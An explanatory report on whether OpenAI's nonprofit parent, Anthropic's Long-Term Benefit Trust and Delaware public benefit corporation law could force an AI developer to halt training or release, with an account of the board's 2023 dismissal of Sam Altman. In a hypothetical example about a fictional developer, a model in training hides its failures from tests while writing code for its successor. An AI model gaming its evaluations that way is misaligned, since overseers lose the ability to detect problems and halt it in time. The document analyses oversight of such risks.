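# Can corporate governance force an AI company to halt? OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

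## What would a company body need in order to force an AI developer to stop?

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, build some of the most capable AI models. Both are public benefit corporations (PBCs), which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the business affects, and a stated public benefit. Each has also given a body other than its investors power over its board. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of OpenAI's commercial company, OpenAI Group PBC. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, elects part of Anthropic's board.

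These arrangements would matter most if a developer's researchers concluded that they could not make the next model safe while customers were waiting for it, rivals were a few months behind and the staff held shares whose value depended on it. Senior people at both companies take the possibility seriously. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting a model to act as its makers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a stop to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes that safe AI is possible. He added in parentheses that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop".

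He published that eleven days after Anthropic's stock market debut, which followed an $81 billion offering, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. The parenthesis records one executive's intention. Company law and a few unusual documents determine whether anybody could make the company stop if its executives, investors and staff wanted to go on.

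### Who decides what in a Delaware company

Both companies are incorporated in Delaware, where stockholders elect the board of directors. Under section 141 of the state's *General Corporation Law*, the board manages the business or oversees those who do. It ordinarily chooses the chief executive and can dismiss that person. The executives hire the researchers, buy the computing power, and decide which models to train and when to sell them.

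Stockholders must act through the board because they have no right to run the business from day to day, as Open Casebook explains. An investor with 60% of the votes who dislikes a training run cannot order the engineers to end it, but he can vote out directors until the board is willing to give the order or appoint a chief executive who will.

Directors owe the company and its stockholders legal duties of care and loyalty, known as fiduciary duties. *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023), a practice note for lawyers, describes directors as agents to whom the stockholders have entrusted their capital. Courts generally defer to business decisions that directors make carefully and loyally, a principle central to *The Delaware Way*, Delaware's own summary of its company law. An ordinary board that stopped a dangerous model on good advice would therefore probably be within its rights,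 but it would have little reason to be stricter than the stockholders who elected it and can remove it.

Founders who want a different result can use several legal devices, including the charter, or certificate of incorporation. This is a company's founding legal document, unlike the OpenAI Charter, which is a 2018 statement of principles. Under Delaware law, the board manages the company by default, but the charter may assign board powers to other people.

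A charter can also create classes of shares with different rights. For example, one class might carry nearly all the profits, while another carries no profits but has the right to elect three directors. Only holders of the second class could remove those three without cause. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company amended its charter after an early funding round to create Class T stock for the Trust alone. This stock gives the trustees their power to elect directors, and Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) presents the stock as the company's main addition to the basic PBC form.

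A nonprofit parent is an organisation without owners that controls a business, usually through shares. Its directors answer to its mission, and investors in the business cannot vote them out. OpenAI has this arrangement, though Fortune (2025) described the commercial company as only "technically" under the nonprofit's control.

Anthropic's Trust is a purpose trust, which has an aim but no beneficiaries. Delaware allows such trusts, with no time limit, provided the aim is "not impossible of attainment", according to a Business Law Today article (2019) on Facebook's use of one to set up independent oversight. In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for particular people, who can take them to court. In a purpose trust, somebody else has to hold the trustees to the aim. Under the Delaware Code's *Trust for other noncharitable purposes* (2020), the trust's terms can name this person, and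 if they don't, the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, appoints one.

### Four kinds of halt

"Pause" and "stop" can refer to very different events, and different people normally decide on each.

| Halt to | What stops | What may go on | Who normally decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Runs that build a new model or improve an existing one | Use and sale of finished models | Executives and research heads |
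| Internal use | Work that staff and automated agents do with a model inside the company | Training, and sale of other models | Executives and research heads |
| Release | Access for customers and the public | Training and internal use | The chief executive, under the company's safety policy |
| The whole business | All of these | Winding up | The board, with a stockholder vote to dissolve the company or sell substantially all of it |

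Most real halts cover less than a whole row of the table. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. The company gives its reasons in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's largest planned runs stayed on hold for longer, while smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. The delay of at least six weeks that Amodei announced in November applies to a single model's pretraining, the first stage of training.

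Companies set out release procedures in their safety policies, which are their own rules on when a model is too dangerous to train or release. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, decided whether to go ahead. They then had to share the decision with the board and the Trust "before moving forward". This advance notice gave directors and trustees a chance to object, but not a vote.

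A company's internal use of its models gets less attention than its releases and may matter more. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. WPXI reported that METR's researchers attributed much of the speedup to help from AI itself. A body that could block only releases could not stop the company from using a model to build the next one, even if that model was too dangerous to sell.

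A board cannot close the whole business on its own, because Delaware law requires a stockholder vote to dissolve a company or sell substantially all its assets. The board cannot avoid that vote by delegating the decision to a committee. Directors could in principle order all work to stop without dissolving the company, but stockholders with enough votes could then replace them.

### Five conditions

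If a company's trustees, or the board of its nonprofit parent, decide that the company must stop and management disagrees, five conditions determine whether it stops.

The body needs to learn of the danger in time, and from somebody besides the executives who want to carry on. Company law does little to ensure this, because section 141(e) protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's own officers. A board that reads a reassuring summary and looks no further therefore runs little legal risk. The body also needs legal authority over the particular kind of halt at issue, since a right to block a release doesn't let it stop a training run. Finally, it needs independence from the people it may have to overrule, which depends in part on whether its members own shares and who can dismiss them.

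The body also needs a way to enforce its decision. Directors do not operate the data centres themselves, so they usually enforce a decision by dismissing a chief executive who refuses to carry it out. Finally, the body has to withstand pressure to reverse its decision. OpenAI's board had the authority to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023. He returned five days later, after a pressure campaign by Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff, according to TIME.

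A company body can also fail in less dramatic ways. Suppose the charter of a fictional developer, Harrow, lets a committee of three outsiders forbid training, internal use or release. The members own no shares, and nobody at the company can remove them. The head of computing takes orders directly from them and would cut off a model within the hour. Harrow has two years of cash, and its investors and staff have agreed in writing to accept whatever the committee decides. But the committee's only information is a report from the research division before each release.

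In March the engineers notice that a model in training has begun to hide its failures from the tests. The head of research thinks his team can fix this by summer, and the next report to the committee is not due until June. Meanwhile the model is writing code for its successor. The training continues through the spring because the committee's members don't know about the problem, although nobody has lied to them or broken a rule. Harrow's committee meets four of the five conditions for forcing a halt, but it doesn't get the information it needs in time to act.

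### Power and duty, veto and replacement

A body with the power to halt may choose not to use it, while one with a duty to halt violates the law or its own founding document if it does nothing. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in 2024 that public benefit corporation status gives a board "a flexibility, not a mandate". He said stockholders would find it harder to sue directors who put safety ahead of profit, but he knew of no way for the public to sue directors who did not.

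The Trust is under somewhat more obligation. Anthropic says the Trust "must use its powers" to see that the company responsibly balances stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people it affects and its public purpose. It would be hard to say when this duty to balance required stopping a training run. To have much force, a duty to halt would need a trigger that an outsider could recognise, and somebody with the right to go to court once that trigger was met.

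Bodies with real power also differ in how directly they can use it. If a body with a veto refuses, the executives no longer have authority to proceed. Delaware law allows this, since a charter may move powers away from the board and may even give some directors more votes than others. A power to replace directors takes longer to use. The trustees have to agree among themselves, remove directors, and find and elect successors. The new board then has to meet, hear management's side and reach a majority before it can order the halt, or dismiss the chief executive and look for one who will order it. Training can continue throughout. The new directors also owe fiduciary duties of their own and are not the trustees' delegates, so they might look at the evidence and side with management.

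Anthropic's Trust exercises its power by replacing directors. Before the company's stock market listing, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Boston 25 News, that the trustees cannot determine everyday decisions and "may not be able to remove a majority" of the directors if they disagree. Still, directors who know that trustees can remove them have a reason to listen early. This power is better suited to a dispute that lasts months than to stopping a release that is days away.

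### Arguments for and against such bodies

The argument for such a body starts from founders' distrust of their own later incentives. People who set up a company before it has much revenue may sincerely intend to put safety first. Later they have investors, a share price and employees whose savings are in the stock. Israel described the conflict to TIME: a developer gains economically from having the best model on the market for longer, while its safety researchers grow more confident in a model the longer they test it. The company can end up putting the economic gain first even if everyone acts in good faith. A body whose members gain nothing from the release can hold the company to its original promise.

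Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who voted as OpenAI directors to dismiss Altman, later concluded in a 2024 Economist article that self-regulation would be unenforceable without external oversight, especially under "the pressure of immense profit incentives", and that governments had to take an active role. Their experience gives their view considerable weight, though they were also explaining their own defeat.

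One argument against such bodies is that they make a company unstable. After Altman's dismissal, Anthropic's investors and clients spent the weekend asking Israel whether the same thing could happen there, and he told them it could not. A bank that builds its services on a model wants to know that a handful of people with no money at stake will not switch it off. But any credible power to halt will worry some customers, and the more completely a company can reassure them, the less its oversight body can do in an emergency.

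The harder objection is that a developer that halts alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a version of this argument on 30 November 2026 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and the first threshold would depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor its model's behaviour. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and the two men cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for common standards.

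Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If "a few months" means three, six weeks is about half the lead over an American rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of a six-to-twelve-month lead over Chinese models.

How much the concern about falling behind a rival should weigh depends on the model and the kind of halt. If the model's risk is moderate and the rival is more careless, falling behind could leave the world worse off. If the developer believes it cannot control its next model, which is the situation these bodies are for, finishing that model adds a second danger to whatever the rival is building. A company that withholds a release but continues training loses revenue and keeps most of its technical lead, whereas one that stops training gives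 up the lead.

Some critics of the companies accept that a lone halt is not enough. Anthony Aguirre, head of the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, said in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that keeping humans in charge of their civilisation would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause". Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that safety requires many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China allows. He would still pause research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the US is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. Lifland is writing about a contest between countries, so his reasoning applies to a single company only if its halt would influence other companies.

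Common standards of the kind OpenAI wants also have a weakness. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on control over frontier AI, points out that an agreement among the leading laboratories does not bind them. Unless governments enforced the limits, each company would still need somebody inside it with the power to make it comply.

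## What does public benefit corporation law require, and who can enforce it?

Delaware's company law covers public benefit corporations (PBCs) in eight short sections, numbered 361 to 368. The rest of the law applies to a PBC as it does to any other company. The special rules cover what directors must weigh, how they report on it, and how large a stake a stockholder needs to sue them over it.

### The stated benefit

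Section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a public benefit corporation (PBC) to name in its charter one or more specific public benefits it will promote. Almost anything qualifies, because the law defines a public benefit as a positive effect, or a reduction in negative effects, on some category of people, communities or interests other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders. The effects can be artistic, religious or technological, among others. None of the subchapter's eight sections gives an official the job of deciding whether a company's chosen benefit is worth promoting.

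Anthropic's charter commits the company to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity". The company has changed this wording at least once. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes the company's earliest document, from 2021, where the aim was "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity".

In a dispute over halting training, both sides could quote the charter's present wording. Directors who wanted to stop would cite "responsibly" and "long term". Executives who wanted to continue would answer that the company exists to *develop* advanced AI and can hardly promote that benefit by not developing any. They might add that humanity gains if a careful company stays ahead of careless ones. Both readings are reasonable, and the charter would give a judge little basis for choosing between them.

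### The duty to balance

Under section 365(a), the board "shall" balance the three interests that define a PBC: the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated public benefit. The remark by Anthropic's former general counsel that PBC status is "a flexibility, not a mandate" is only half right, because directors must do the balancing. They have flexibility in how they do it, since the section does not rank or weight the interests, or name an event, such as a failed safety test, at which one must take priority.

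Section 365(b) protects the directors. A director owes no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the stated benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic's beneficiary is humanity, so its directors owe humanity no duty on that basis. The subsection also creates a safe harbour, under which a court must treat directors as having done their duty to the company and its stockholders if their decision was informed and disinterested, and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

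A director can own the company's stock and still count as "disinterested". Under section 365(c), stock ownership alone does not create a conflict of interest unless it would in an ordinary corporation. Anthropic's seven founders together hold about 10% of the company, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. At the offer price, that stake was worth roughly $150 billion, an average of about $21 billion each. A founder on the board could vote against a halt that would wipe out much of that wealth, and would probably not lose the safe harbour just for owning the stock.

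Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director without a conflict of interest who fails to balance interests as the statute requires has not acted disloyally or in bad faith. This matters because a Delaware charter can excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty. Founders who want directors to risk paying damages for a failure to balance could have the charter define it as disloyalty. OpenAI instead adopted a charter clause on safety decisions that is stricter than the statute, after talks with two state attorneys general.

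### The first ruling

Delaware created the public benefit corporation in 2013. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, by Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, reports that there was no direct case law before July 2026, so lawyers had to guess how a judge would apply the statute. Their firm, Wilson Sonsini, helped design Anthropic's Trust.

The case concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. The company had to hold $17 million in cash by the end of January 2025 and could not raise it. Two funds that already owned about a quarter of the company offered $20 million, on terms that let them convert their existing loans into stock and own nearly 85% of it. A committee of three independent directors hired its own lawyers and financial adviser and invited competing offers. In March the committee accepted the funds' deal,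 although holders of more than half the stock had written to object and ask for a vote. Stockholders with almost 30% of the shares sued the committee.

Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook of the Court of Chancery dismissed their claims in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (2026). The plaintiffs had complained that the committee should have searched harder for a better deal. Cook answered that PBC directors must consider three interests, so a plaintiff who calls them uninformed must plead facts about all three, and a better price serves only one. He then read the phrase about ordinary, sound judgment as a test for waste. Quoting an earlier decision, he said a company commits waste only if it gets "nothing whatsoever for what it gave", and MPower had received the cash it needed.

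The funds avoided liability too, because they could not have aided a breach that the committee had not committed. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) highlights this effect on parties other than the directors. Stockholders of an AI company might claim that a large investor aided a breach of duty by pressing the board into releasing a dangerous model. That claim would also fail if the safe harbour protected the directors.

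### Does the duty to balance ever require a halt?

One can reasonably argue that the law requires directors to halt if the company cannot control its model. Such a model could materially affect everyone alive, and a catastrophe would also defeat the company's stated public benefit. No profit would make up for that. Directors who saw the evidence and continued would be serving stockholders' financial interests at the complete expense of the people affected and the public benefit. It is hard to see how a person of ordinary, sound judgment could call that balancing or approve of it.

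This is hard to sustain as a legal argument because directors seldom face so clear a danger. Some researchers will tell them that the model is unsafe, others will say that a fix will be ready by summer, and somebody will point out that a rival is three months behind. A board that listens to all of this, records its reasons and carries on has balanced the interests, even if it gets the answer wrong. Cook's reading of the safe harbour gives the board further protection. A training run that is likely to produce a saleable model gives the company something of value for its money, so even a reckless run would not be waste as long as it looked profitable.

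That last step may not hold up in a harder case. Cook is a trial judge, and he was ruling on a financing deal, where it makes sense to ask what the company received in exchange. A judge with the researchers' own written warnings in front of him might return to the plainer meaning of the statute, but nobody has tested this in court.

The requirement that directors be *informed* looks like a better basis for a suit seeking a halt. A board that never asked for the safety results, or never asked what the model could do to people outside the company, has arguably failed to inform itself about an interest it must weigh. The MPower plaintiffs argued too late, and without supporting facts, that the directors had done no balancing. Cook remarked that they could have used their right under section 220 to inspect the company's books and records, but had not. Better-prepared plaintiffs would use that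 right to get the board's minutes before suing.

*Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026), by two Delaware lawyers, advises directors to record their consideration of each interest in formal minutes and board papers. A board that does this removes most of the basis for a claim that it decided without proper information. It will also have had to look at the safety evidence, so the threat of a suit may do some good even if no plaintiff ever wins. But a plaintiff who did win would have shown only that the directors were not properly informed. The natural remedy is for them to decide again, and they could reach the same decision.

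### The report and the right to sue

Section 366 requires the directors of a PBC to report on the company's progress at least every two years. The report must state the objectives the board has set for promoting the public benefit and the interests of people affected, the standards the board uses to measure progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company has done. The board therefore chooses the objectives and standards and also assesses the results. It owes the report only to stockholders. A charter can require more, such as yearly reports, publication or certification by an outsider, but none of these requirements applies by default.

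An AI developer can train and sell several models in two years, so a biennial report would usually arrive long after any decision about a particular model. Public benefit is also hard to measure, even for a board that reports more often. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press in the report carried by Boston 25 News that people immersed in Silicon Valley might not ask the right questions about public benefit or understand how to measure it. Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, expects a stock market listing to do more for openness because investors will ask many questions and the company will want their trust.

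If the report reveals a failure, only stockholders can sue over it. Section 367 requires plaintiffs suing to enforce the balancing duty to own, individually or together, at least 2% of the company's shares. For a company listed on a national exchange, the threshold is 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. A member of the public, a user harmed by the model or a safety organisation without shares cannot sue to enforce this duty, though they may have other claims, such as for an injury.

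The two thresholds differ greatly for a company of Anthropic's size. Its shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading, and The Paypers put the value of the outstanding shares at about $1.3 trillion.

| | Company value | 2% of the shares | What plaintiffs need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, listed | About $1.3 trillion | About $26 billion | $2 million, or 20,583 shares at $97.17 |
| OpenAI, unlisted | $1.25 trillion (reported target in a funding round) | About $25 billion | About $25 billion |

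Listing therefore cut the stake that Anthropic's stockholders need to sue by a factor of about 13,000, to less than 1/600,000 of the company. Twenty people with $100,000 of stock each could meet the threshold together, and so could a small group of long-serving employees. At OpenAI, only the Foundation and a few very large investors are likely to hold enough, and smaller investors would probably fall short even if they combined their shares. OpenAI's threshold would drop in the same way if it listed, which The Paypers reports could happen as early as 2027.

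A low threshold helps investors who think the board is too cautious at least as much as those who think it isn't cautious enough. Section 367 covers any action to enforce the balancing requirement, including one by a stockholder who thinks the board sacrificed too much money for safety. If a pause cut Anthropic's value by 5%, stockholders would lose about $65 billion in total, and a holder at the threshold would lose $100,000. Investors who have lost money are probably more likely to sue. The same safe harbour would apply to both kinds of suit, so a careful board has little to fear from either.

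Open Casebook notes that general corporate law sets no such minimum shareholding for a derivative suit, in which a stockholder sues on the company's behalf, usually against its own directors. The PBC form thus adds a public purpose but makes it harder to sue over that purpose than over most other failures by a board.

A lawsuit is also too slow for most decisions about a model. The MPower plaintiffs filed their complaint on 6 August 2025 and asked the court to expedite the case. The court refused two weeks later, and the case was dismissed on 29 July 2026, almost a year after the filing. The Court of Chancery can move much faster when it agrees to expedite a case, but plaintiffs would first have to know about the training run they wanted to stop.

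### What an ordinary company could do anyway

An ordinary board can pause for safety because courts defer to its decisions under the business judgment rule. They presume that disinterested directors decided in good faith and on proper information. To overcome this presumption, a plaintiff who alleges carelessness must show gross negligence, which Delaware judges treat as close to recklessness.

A public benefit corporation differs from an ordinary company in the purpose its directors must serve. Directors of an ordinary company must seek long-term value for stockholders, and may consider other people's interests only as a means to that end. A safety pause is usually compatible with that duty. A board that withheld a model because it broke into other companies' computers could cite the risk of lawsuits, lost customers and regulatory scrutiny. Stockholders who sued would almost certainly lose,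 because the board had made a plausible judgment about the company's future profits.

Greco and Guarnera describe the PBC safe harbour as, in effect, a business judgment rule written into the statute. In 2025 Delaware amended section 144 of its company law to give both PBCs and ordinary corporations a further safe harbour for decisions by disinterested directors. Cook wrote that this amendment would almost certainly have protected MPower's committee too. PBC status therefore makes rather little difference to whether a court will overturn a pause.

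PBC status helps more when directors cannot honestly justify a decision by long-term profit. Suppose a board concludes that stopping its next model will permanently hand the market to a rival and that stockholders will never recover the money, but that it should stop anyway because the model might kill people. In an ordinary company, minutes recording that reasoning would be strong evidence for stockholders suing the directors. A PBC's directors can record it because the law tells them to consider giving up profit for the people affected.

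The public benefit form also gives investors notice. Anthropic warned in its prospectus, NDTV Profit reports, that pursuing its public benefit could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities even at a near-term cost to stockholders. The warning did not keep buyers away. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) describes demand strong enough to push the offer price above its planned range. Buyers may accept the risk of a halt, or they may think one will never come.

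### Selling the company

PBC status makes the largest legal difference when someone wants to buy control of the company. Under the Revlon rule, named after a 1986 case about the cosmetics maker, directors of an ordinary corporation who sell control must seek the best price reasonably available. Cook quoted Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, as saying that the board therefore may not consider which bidder would be the most responsible steward of the business.

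Gadinis illustrated this with Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter. In his view, even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate, they would have breached their duties by refusing him, because he offered far more than their advisers said the company was worth. This perhaps puts it too strongly. In Strine's account, the price rule binds a board once it has decided to sell, and before then the board has more room to refuse. But once Twitter was for sale, distrust of the buyer would not have been a lawful reason to take less money.

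Cook held that this duty to get the best price does not bind the directors of a PBC, because a board that must balance three interests cannot pursue only one of them. He left open whether courts should examine such sales more strictly than everyday decisions, perhaps by asking whether the directors balanced the interests within a range of reasonableness.

Suppose Harrow, the fictional developer, stops training its next model and its share price falls by half. A rival that openly plans to restart the run offers twice the market price. If Harrow is an ordinary corporation and has put itself up for sale, its directors will struggle to reject the rival in favor of a lower bidder who would maintain the halt. The directors of a PBC can choose the lower bid and openly give the halt as their reason.

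Directors can also choose the rival. MPower's committee used the same freedom to give control to two lenders because the company needed cash, over the objections of holders of most of the stock. The law protects whichever choice an informed and disinterested board makes. But stockholders with enough votes can replace a board that refuses a high offer, unless the company's share classes prevent it, as Anthropic's partly do.

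### Listed companies, and leaving the form

The PBC form has rarely been tested under pressure. The Associated Press lists the spectacles company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software developer Veeva Systems as publicly traded PBCs, all far smaller than the two AI developers. Veeva is the most useful precedent. It went public in 2013 as a conventional corporation and converted in 2021, which shows that investors in an established technology company will accept the form, but not how they behave when the mission costs them a great deal of money. Kreps expects the real test "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly", and a company that sells glasses or insurance may never have to choose between its purpose and most of its revenue.

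A company can also stop being a PBC by amending its charter, the same way an existing business becomes one. In Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017), the heading of section 363 still referred to the votes required for certain amendments and mergers, and to appraisal rights, which let a dissenting stockholder have a court set a fair price for his shares. The present section 363 deals only with mergers involving nonprofits. Charter amendments now follow the general rule, under which the board proposes the change and holders of a majority of the voting shares approve it, unless the charter requires a larger vote. The people the stated benefit is meant to help have no vote.

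Musk's AI company, xAI, has already incorporated as a benefit corporation in Nevada, with the purpose of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". Nevada law was stricter in one respect than the Delaware law that governs OpenAI and Anthropic. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* explains that xAI had to have an outsider assess its public impact every year and publish a report. The press learned of xAI's status from a late November 2023 filing, which Peterson discussed alongside Musk's long-expressed worries about AI in *Musk's xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With 'Positive Impact' Goal*.

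By May 2024, about six months later, xAI had dropped its public benefit corporation status. Musk was in litigation with OpenAI at the time. According to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which relays a CNBC report, records held by Nevada's secretary of state showed the change, but it did not become public until the following year.

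## Why did the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman fail in November 2023?

OpenAI was not a public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2023. Its directors had a simpler duty than PBC directors, who must balance mission and profit, because OpenAI's contracts put the mission first. The directors also had the power to dismiss Altman, yet he was back within five days.

### The structure of 2019 to 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. By 2019 its leaders wanted billions of dollars for computing power, far more than donations would bring in, so they created what OpenAI (2019) called a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to an agreed multiple of their investment, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion.

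The nonprofit's board controlled all of OpenAI's entities. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) describes the structure. The nonprofit owned a small company that existed only to manage the others. That company ran a partnership, in which outside investors and employees held interests. It also ran an operating company, in which the partnership held a majority stake and Microsoft held 49%. Investors had no vote on who sat on the nonprofit's board.

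The operating company's agreement said that the mission and the OpenAI Charter "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit", as quoted by Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed OpenAI's later restructuring plans. The agreement also warned investors that they could lose everything and advised them to treat their investment "in the spirit of a donation". Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and only directors without a stake could vote where the investors' interests might conflict with the mission. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* explains that the board could also end Microsoft's licences to OpenAI's technology by declaring that the company had built artificial general intelligence (AGI).

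In November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: chief executive Sam Altman, president and board chairman Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were independent and held no equity: Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Under the bylaws, a majority could remove any director by written consent, without a meeting or advance warning. A majority of six is four, so the independent directors needed at least one insider to join them.

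Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo could not have removed Altman earlier in 2023, even with Ilya Sutskever's vote. The board then had nine members, so their four votes would have been one short of a majority. Three other directors resigned during the year, which left a board of six.

### From 17 to 22 November

By Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three independent directors had agreed to dismiss Altman. Around noon that day in California, Sutskever told Altman on a video call, minutes before the public heard the news. OpenAI (2023) said the board dismissed Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its work. The directors named the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, as interim chief executive and anticipated "a seamless transition". They also removed Brockman as chairman, but expected him to stay at the company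 and report to the new chief executive.

Brockman quit that day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported that three more people left within hours, including Jakub Pachocki, then director of research. Microsoft had received almost no notice of the dismissal.

On Saturday investors began to press for Altman's return. The directors discussed his return and reportedly agreed in principle to resign, but a deadline passed without a deal. They also talked to Anthropic, a competitor, that weekend. In a sworn deposition nearly two years later, available as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever described a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He recalled that he was "very unhappy about it" and that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and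 the talks ended almost at once.

After the deposition became public, Toner wrote that she had not brought about the call and that Sutskever was wrong to remember the others as favouring a merger, Marketing AI Institute reports. Both agree that the call took place, and Sutskever confirmed it again at trial in 2026, according to Republic World's *OpenAI showdown*. A merger had some basis in OpenAI's own commitments. When it created the capped-profit company, OpenAI said it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if investors got nothing, to avoid a race in which safety would suffer.

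On Sunday Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. Murati, whom the board had appointed two days earlier, was trying to rehire both men. That night the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days.

On Monday 20 November Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team. OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and Altman came back. By the usual count 745 of 770 employees signed, or about 97%; Good Morning America reported that nearly all of about 800 did. Murati signed first, according to an account of Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志 (*因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？*, 2026). Sutskever also signed,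 and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal.

The staff also had money at stake. Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt.

Late on Tuesday 21 November, California time, the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever would leave the board. D'Angelo would stay, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chairman, and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman and Brockman gave up their board seats and accepted an investigation. Microsoft soon gained a non-voting observer on the board. In his message to the company on his return, which OpenAI published, Altman wrote that "we didn't lose a single employee" and thanked Microsoft for having been ready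 to hire everyone.

### Why the directors dismissed him

The directors said little at the time beyond that one sentence, and the fuller record took years to come out. Much of it comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's turn towards profit, which a jury rejected in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

The earliest detailed account came from the law firm WilmerHale, which a committee of Taylor and Summers hired in December 2023. Its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. According to the summary OpenAI published the following March, they concluded that the board dismissed Altman because trust between him and the directors had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors and customers. They also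 found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion" in dismissing him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

According to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024), OpenAI never published the full report, so outsiders cannot check the summary against the evidence. The two men on the committee that commissioned it also got their board seats through the settlement. Neither fact shows that the findings are wrong, and Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt the men's independence.

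Toner's explanation overlaps with WilmerHale's. A week after the settlement she wrote that the decision "was about the board's ability to effectively supervise the company" and denied that the directors had wanted to slow OpenAI down. At the 2026 trial she described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, as CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. She had given examples in a 2024 interview, saying that Altman had not told the board in advance that ChatGPT would be released, had not told it that he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and had given it inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes.

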